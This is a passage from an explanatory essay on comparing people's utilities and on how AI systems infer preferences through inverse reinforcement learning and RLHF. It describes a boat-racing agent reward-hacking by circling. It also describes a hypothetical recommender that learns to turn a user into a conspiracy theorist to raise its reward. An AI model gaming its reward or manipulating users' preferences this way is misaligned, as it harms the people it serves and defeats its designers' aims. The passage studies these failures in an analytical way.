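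The legal scholar Matthew Adler adds that some people's lives are too different from the councillor's for her to imagine them as her own. If she could not have Ben's characteristics without becoming someone else, she cannot ask what it would be like for her to have them. Adler suggests replacing empathy with sympathy, so that she asks what she would want for Ben out of concern for him.

Extended preferences are preferences about living as one person or another. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) think that such preferences make more sense than critics allow but won't rescue the view that well-being is preference satisfaction. Depending on the details, a theory based on them will conflict with the ordinary preference theory, allow too few comparisons between people, or have other odd and unattractive implications.

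In their other paper on the subject, Greaves and Lederman consider what to do when councillors disagree. We then need a rule for combining the councillors' rankings of lives, and Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can meet a few modest conditions at once. Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the condition that the combined ranking of two lives may depend only on how the councillors rank those two. Averaging the councillors' utilities instead would require putting those utilities on one scale, which is the problem we started with.

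Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, agrees that preferences alone cannot support comparisons between people. He takes this as a reason to reject the view that preferences are our only source of information about well-being, not as a reason to stop comparing people. This seems right to me. A councillor who imagines Ben waiting for a bus in the rain may well learn how much the route matters to him, but she is then judging how good his life would be, which takes more than a list of his preferences.

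### Giving everyone the same range

A simpler proposal is to score each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. The scores for Ana, Ben and Cleo already have this form. If we accept them as comparable, a unit of Ben's utility counts as much as a unit of Ana's, and the pool wins.

The trouble is that the result depends on which outcomes we include. Suppose someone mentions an Olympic pool, which the town could never afford. Ana and Cleo would each gain as much by moving from P to the Olympic pool as from R to P. Ben likes it no better than P. The Olympic pool now gets 1 from Ana and Cleo, and their other scores are halved:

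| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

The compromise wins because someone mentioned an option that the town cannot have.

Hausman avoids this by using the full range of lives a person has ever conceived of, from the worst to the best. He argues that anyone who equates well-being with preference satisfaction must compare people in this way. Suppose Jill and Ira are each living the worst life they can conceive. Neither has any preference satisfied to any degree, so neither's preferences can be less satisfied than the other's. Someone who insists that Jill's life is worse than Ira's must be considering something besides preference satisfaction, such as how much pain she feels. The same argument applies to the best lives they can conceive.

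The rule requires cardinal utilities with a top and a bottom. Hausman says that with rankings alone, we can compare people only when they are at the very top or bottom of their rankings. We cannot compare positions in between by counting the options above and below them, because there is no single correct way to count options, and gambles add infinitely many more.

Hausman does not recommend the rule. It implies, for example, that someone who can imagine great bliss is worse off than a less imaginative person with the same life, because her life is further from the best she can imagine. He argues that the rule is the only way to compare people if well-being is preference satisfaction, and he rejects that theory of well-being because the rule's results are unacceptable. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Weintraub replies that he has not shown the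 rule to be the only way. She adds that if unacceptable comparisons are enough to reject a theory, other plausible theories of what is good for people may fail too.

Most defenders of the rule argue that it is fair, like giving every citizen one vote. Fairness is a reasonable ground for using the rule, but it doesn't show that Ben and Ana gain equally.

It would also be hard to apply. Suppose the difference between the pool and the bus route is 1% of Ana's and Cleo's full ranges and 2% of Ben's. His unit is then worth twice theirs, and the compromise wins. To learn these percentages, an interviewer would have to offer them gambles between the best and worst lives they can imagine, and an error of one percentage point could change the result.

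### Counting noticeable steps

In 1881 Edgeworth proposed a natural unit, the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice. He held that these increases are equal for everyone, and called this a first principle that nobody could prove.

Ng tries to derive it from something more basic. He begins with the fact that people cannot notice very small differences, such as an extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. His main assumption, for an even number of people, is that if at least half of them prefer x to y and nobody prefers y to x, then x is better for society. At least half the people notice that they are better off with x, and any losses to the others are too small to notice.

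The assumption also applies in reverse, when half the people are noticeably worse off. Ng concludes that if half gain just less than they can notice, and the other half lose just less than they can notice, the total effect is zero. He assumes here that small changes in utility never cause sudden jumps in social welfare. Now make two changes of this kind to a group of four:

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
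|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both together | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects social welfare, so taking two steps from the fourth person and giving two to the first doesn't affect it either. The same argument works for any two people, so everyone's steps count equally.

If Ben can notice 20 steps between the pool and the bus route, and Ana and Cleo can notice 10 each, his unit is worth twice theirs. Applying these units to the gaps from their gambles gives totals of 20 steps for P, 21 for Q and 20 for R.

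Ng's reasoning is neat, but it already compares people by assuming that a gain one person can just notice outweighs a loss that another just fails to notice. If Ben notices only large changes in how he feels, a loss just too small for him to notice might be greater than Ana's smallest noticeable gain. Ng's assumption rules this out, and I don't see how we could check it.

Counting steps may also give different utilities than the gambles do. Ana might notice five steps from the bus route to the compromise and five more to the pool, which would put Q at 0.5 for her instead of 0.9. An experimenter can vary the sugar in a cup of coffee, but it is hard to see how anyone would count the steps between a pool and a bus route.

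### Money as the common unit

In practice, governments often compare people by what they would pay. The amounts are all in euros, so they are easy to add. Suppose Ana and Cleo would each pay up to €200 to get the pool instead of the bus route, and Ben would pay up to €100 for the reverse. These sums are small, so we can assume that what they would pay for the compromise is proportional to their scores.

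| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | €200 | €180 | €0 |
| Ben | €0 | €40 | €100 |
| Cleo | €200 | €80 | €0 |
| Total | €400 | €300 | €100 |
| Total if Ben's euros count four times | €400 | €420 | €400 |

By this measure, the pool wins easily. But Ben may offer less than Ana because he has less money, not because he cares less about the bus. When we add up euros, we give more weight to the preferences of the rich, because they give up less of what matters to them with each euro they pay.

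Economists can correct for this by multiplying each person's payment by the value of an extra euro to that person. They often assume that utility rises with the logarithm of income, so that an extra euro is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If Ana and Cleo each earn €80,000 a year and Ben earns €20,000, a euro is worth four times as much to Ben as to either of them. The compromise then wins, as the last row of the table shows.

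Robbins's objection applies to this correction as well. Standard gambles over different incomes could test whether Ben's and Ana's utilities each follow a logarithm. But the correction also assumes that Ben and Ana would get the same benefit from a euro at the same income. Ben may need expensive medicine, which would make a euro worth more to him than his income suggests, or he may have cheap tastes and hardly miss it. The pool wins if a euro is worth three times as much to him as to Ana and Cleo, but the bus route wins if it is worth five times as much.

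## Letting a machine infer the preferences

The council had to decide what to ask its residents and how to interpret their answers. A machine could do part of this work by inferring what Ana, Ben and Cleo want, either from the trips they take or from their answers to thousands of questions about which of two plans they prefer.

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) became interested in inferring preferences because aims that people specify by hand often go wrong. For example, a program trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners never finished the course, because it had learned to score highly by driving in circles, crashing as it went.

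### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. The programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. That reward function serves as a utility function.

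Suppose Ben uses the nearest bus stop on dry days, but walks four more minutes to one with a shelter when it rains. His behaviour fits a reward function in which staying dry is worth more than four minutes of walking. It also fits a reward of 0 for everything, since every route is then as good as any other. In an early method published in 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell therefore looked for the rewards under which a person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

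Later methods allow for mistakes by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning they are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. In the usual version, if the sheltered stop is worth 1 more to Ben than the nearest one, he picks it about 73% of the time. This works for random mistakes. But if Ben takes a long way round every day because he has never noticed a short cut, a machine using this method will infer that he likes the walk.

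### Any aim fits any behaviour

Suppose a woman takes cake instead of fruit every day. She may like cake and choose well, dislike it and choose badly, or not care and act from habit. All three explanations predict exactly what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents her aims, and a "planner" p, which turns aims into actions and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her behaviour π is the result of applying one to the other:

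p(R) = π.

A machine can observe only the behaviour, π. The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the rewards are.

Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple:

| Her rewards | Her planner | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward | None |
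| −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Every choice |
| 0 for everything | Does the same things whatever the rewards are | None, since nothing matters to her |

Observing her more cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine can predict her perfectly in every situation. The theorem also applies if the machine asks her what she prefers, because her answers are behaviour too, and a planner can include a tendency to lie or misjudge herself.

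If a machine has no other information about a person's aims, then whatever plan it follows, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

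Any explanation of the woman's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, since running the planner on the rewards produces that behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than a bare description of what she does. Each pair in the table is such a description plus a few instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever she does". The three pairs are therefore about as short as an explanation can be, and a machine that is built to favour short explanations will favour them.

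Simplicity also fails to distinguish an explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner seek the lowest total instead of the highest, her behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, so a machine could conclude that she hates everything she appears to love.

A sensible explanation is probably much longer. It would have to record how strong each of her biases is and where it applies. For instance, anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The explanation would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that, as with the four gambles in the Allais paradox.

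Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, since nobody can measure the length of an explanation that hasn't been written. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Their argument therefore needs a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition. Even so, a defender of simplicity would have to explain how choosing the simplest explanation could distinguish a person's aims from their exact opposite.

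### What has to be assumed

The machine needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must already share many of these, because they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Almost anyone who watched the woman in the canteen would say that she likes cake. We could have the machine assume, for example, that people seldom do the opposite of what they want when nothing stops them, and that someone who regrets a choice may have made a mistake.

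A machine can learn a good deal about people's preferences with assumptions like these. Armstrong and Mindermann describe methods that estimate a person's preferences together with a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning. They call a 2019 study promising, in which the program starts with a model of the planner as noisily rational and then adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors. Like the economists' models of mistakes, these methods are only as reliable as the theory of error they start from.

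The theorem shows that assumptions are necessary. This causes little trouble in Ben's case, since nobody seriously doubts that he dislikes getting wet. But when a worker plans to eat an apple and then asks for a Mars bar, reasonable people would build in different assumptions, and the machine would return different preferences as a result.

### Training on comparisons

Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A program called a reward model learns to predict their picks by giving each answer a score. Developers then adjust the chatbot to give answers that score highly, while keeping it close to the original version.

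The reward model usually uses the formula from choice experiments, in which the chance that someone picks one option over another depends on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if one option scores 2 points higher, the chance of picking it is about 88%.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this procedure: each person has a preference between the answers, the task captures that preference, and combining the picks recovers the truth when people disagree. Preference reversals and changeable answers already cast doubt on the first two. The third matters most to a utilitarian, because it concerns how to combine the preferences of people who want different things.

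### A vote in disguise

Suppose a reward model learns from Ana, Ben and Cleo, who compare the pool (P), the compromise (Q) and the bus route (R) two at a time. The model doesn't record who gave which answer, so it has to fit one set of scores to all three people.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the scores then rank the options by a voting rule called the Borda count, if every pair comes up equally often. Under this rule, each voter gives an option one point for every other option she ranks below it.

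| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cleo | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The fitted scores would be about 0.47 for P, 0 for Q and −0.47 for R. This puts the compromise exactly halfway between the other two, though the gambles show that Ana values it at 0.9 and Cleo at 0.4. The scores also don't reflect how much Ben has at stake. If a unit of his utility is worth three of Ana's, the bus route has the largest sum of utilities, but the comparisons don't change, so the pool still scores highest.

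Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poor families. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20% each gain 20. Showing it raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but four out of five users prefer the answer without it, so a chatbot trained on their comparisons learns to leave it out.

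The count also depends on which options people compare. Suppose the council adds three slightly worse versions of the bus route, R, and each resident ranks them directly below the original. P now gets 5 points each from Ana and Cleo, for a total of 10. R gets 3 from each of them and 5 from Ben, for a total of 11. R wins, although nobody's opinion of it has changed.

People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the original vote, if Ben pretends to like the compromise best, it gets 4 points and ties with the pool, which he likes least.

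Pooling does work in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks options by average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every option and are independent of one another. Random error fits this description fairly well, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because a few people depart a long way from the average on one option. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons like these, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

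Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, so that developers can see where hidden differences matter. They tried it on data in which some people had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when the two were combined. This drop revealed the conflict without anyone labelling it. When they judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 13% of tests designed to provoke this, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Avoiding answers that someone might score very low is sensible for safety, but it differs from maximizing the sum.

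### How much utility pooling can lose

Real people answer less consistently than Ana, Ben and Cleo, and their inconsistency gives some information about the strength of their preferences, because people waver less when they care more. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility a method can lose when people answer this way. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

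In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how reliably people pick what is better for them. At β = 5, a person picks the better option 99% of the time if its utility is higher by 1, and 62% of the time if its utility is higher by 0.1.

Now suppose a town has many possible plans, one of which is a clinic. A fifth of the residents would gain 1 from the clinic and nothing from any other plan. The rest would gain 0.1 from any plan except the clinic. Against each other plan, the clinic wins

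0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 38% ≈ 50%

of comparisons. The other plans also split evenly against each other, so the data look like coin tosses throughout. If each resident answers only once, no method can tell which plan is the clinic. Yet the clinic gives an average utility of 0.20, and every other plan gives 0.08. A method that has to guess will usually lose more than half of the utility available.

The loss arises because answers are a poor measure of large differences. The clinic's supporters have ten times as much at stake as its opponents, but their answers are only about four times as far from an even split. In general, the distortion is at least

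(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. If developers don't limit how far the chatbot moves from its starting version, the distortion can exceed the minimum but not its square, which is about 6.4 in this case. If they keep it close to the starting version, as they do in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. One set of scores often cannot fit all the comparisons, so the reward model is least accurate for pairs that people rarely compared, and the chatbot may have to choose between those options.

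An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat more than half the time. This would not help Ben, because the pool beats both alternatives by two to one, so it wins here too.

These figures are worst cases in a model and don't show how far any actual chatbot falls short. The model also gives everyone the same β, which puts people on one scale by assumption. A method that relies on the noise will therefore give Ben's preferences less weight if he answers carelessly.

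### Telling disagreement from noise

Before deciding how to weigh conflicting preferences, we need to know whether people really disagree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that attributes conflicting labels to ambiguous questions and differing values as well as error, and that finds majority votes can under-represent some social groups. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model meant to reduce noise in such labels while keeping genuine disagreements.

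It matters whether a person's choice is a mistake or reflects a real preference. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Alice chooses between three routes on a map. One time in ten, she mistakes the second-best route for the best. If the map shows her only the best and the worst, she always picks the best. But if she really prefers the route that the map leaves out, the shorter list makes her worse off.

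Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what the data can reveal. Suppose a town splits evenly between a pool and a bus route. At least three situations would produce that result:

| | Two residents give different answers | One resident changes her answer when asked again | Residents who decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same wavering preference | 50% | 50% | 0% |
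| Half firmly prefer each option | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous answers to a forced choice supply only the first column, which is the same in every row, so they can't distinguish the three situations. Asking the same people twice identifies the firm split, because the gap between how often two people give different answers and how often one person changes her answer depends only on lasting disagreement. Letting people decline to choose identifies the third situation. A surveyor has to do both to separate all three.

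Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on artificial data built to match their theory. They assume that a person's second answer is independent of her first once we know her settled views, which fails if she remembers her first answer. The kidney study disguised its repeated questions to prevent this. People may also keep disagreeing because some of them are mistaken. If half the town wrongly believes that the bus will stop at the hospital, repeating the question will produce the same split.

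### Systems that change what people want

A machine that learns our preferences may also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical recommender system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each later one +100.

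Suppose that leaving Bob alone scores 0. Over ten recommendations, the conspiracy theories score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so a system designed to maximize the total will show them. This can happen without any programmer intending it, because the system can learn to exploit the way Bob changes as it would any other fact about the world. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks have the same incentive, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

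The system in this example follows Hare's rule, which counts each preference at the time a person holds it. We could instead score everything by Bob's preferences at the start, as Harsanyi's rule would. The system would then leave him alone. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when it began to learn about him, it would keep supplying conspiracy theories and gain nothing by helping him stop being one. Making the system look only one step ahead would also protect Bob, since the first recommendation scores −100. But Carroll and colleagues find that short horizons can create incentives of their own.

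"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences a system should serve. Each rule either rewards the system for influencing the person in some way that seems wrong, or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many settings.

They also point out that you cannot tell from the numbers alone which influence is wrong, because the same figures can describe a change that most people would welcome. The woman in the village who sees no use for a reading course might score her first lesson at −100 and every later one at 100. A programmer who wants a system to encourage her and leave Bob alone has to tell it how the two changes differ.

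### A machine that stays uncertain

Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, proposes that machines should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people stop it.

Suppose a program that manages Ana's bills detects that she hasn't used her gym membership for two months. It calculates a 60% chance that she has forgotten it, in which case cancelling would leave her 10 better off, and a 40% chance that she has been ill and means to go back, in which case cancelling would leave her 10 worse off. Cancelling without asking has an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the program asks first and Ana knows what she wants, it cancels only when that helps her, and the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the program instead put the chance that she had forgotten at 100%, it would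 calculate no gain from asking.

The argument depends on how well Ana judges. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 6 − 10e. If she is wrong more than 40% of the time, the program does better by ignoring her. How far it should defer to her therefore depends on how rational it takes her to be, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this can't be determined from behaviour. Deference is safest if the designers make the program assume that people judge well, which is one of the assumptions they have to make without proof.

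Uncertainty also helps only if the truth is one of the possibilities the program considers. Ana may keep up her membership because she wants the gym to survive. If the program considers only forgetfulness and illness, more data will make it more confident in a wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which a faulty model of someone's aims led to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

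Supporters of Russell's proposal can reply that a machine certain of the wrong aim would be worse, and that designers can widen the range of possibilities the machine considers. This is a good reason to prefer an uncertain machine to a certain one, but it doesn't show that the machine should be uncertain about preferences rather than something else.

### Whether preferences are the right target

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects to relying on preference rankings, mainly because they mix a person's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her family has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or afraid of what her colleagues think. Similarly, a social network that serves a user's preferences may treat compulsive scrolling as if it were the contact with friends that she wanted.

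They also object that a ranking leaves out people's reasons. People may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or look after their health to be there for their children. Knowing these reasons helps others work out what those people would want in a new situation, and gives people who disagree something to discuss. If one group ranks free speech above removing harmful posts and another does the reverse, the rankings make this look like a difference of taste.

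*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides some evidence that reasons and meanings matter. It analyses what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of replies. But some people who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. Choosing between two answers would not reveal which of these a person had in mind. The replies came from English-speaking online workers and averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first more than what people would want after thinking it over.

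Edelman and colleagues would replace rankings with "thick models of value", which record what a person cares about, why, and how it fits with her other values and her community's norms. For example, if someone asks for help with her health, an assistant might find out that she wants energy and enjoyment rather than the longest possible life.

A defender of preferences can answer that informed preferences already leave out much of what Edelman and colleagues dislike. For example, an addict who wants to be cured does not have an informed preference for the drug. Edelman and colleagues reply that such corrections bring in judgments from outside the theory, since somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which circumstances distort a choice. The long dispute over how to correct preferences supports their reply.

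The same reply applies to their own proposal. Somebody has to decide what counts as a value rather than a taste or a fad, and a company or government that made that decision could overrule people while claiming to serve what they really care about. Edelman and colleagues say that their models restrict only the form of a value, as grammar restricts the form of a sentence, and leave its content to each person. That gives people some protection, but a rule that admits love and excludes fashion also restricts content.

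They describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples, so nobody can yet compare it fairly with reward models. A single reward function assumes complete preferences, as Wang (2025) explains in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, and their approach might avoid this known weakness. But a utilitarian sum needs more than a richer description of preferences. Even if a machine learned that one resident wants the bus route because she loves her brother and that another wants the pool because it keeps his back from hurting, it would still need a number for each of them on the same scale.
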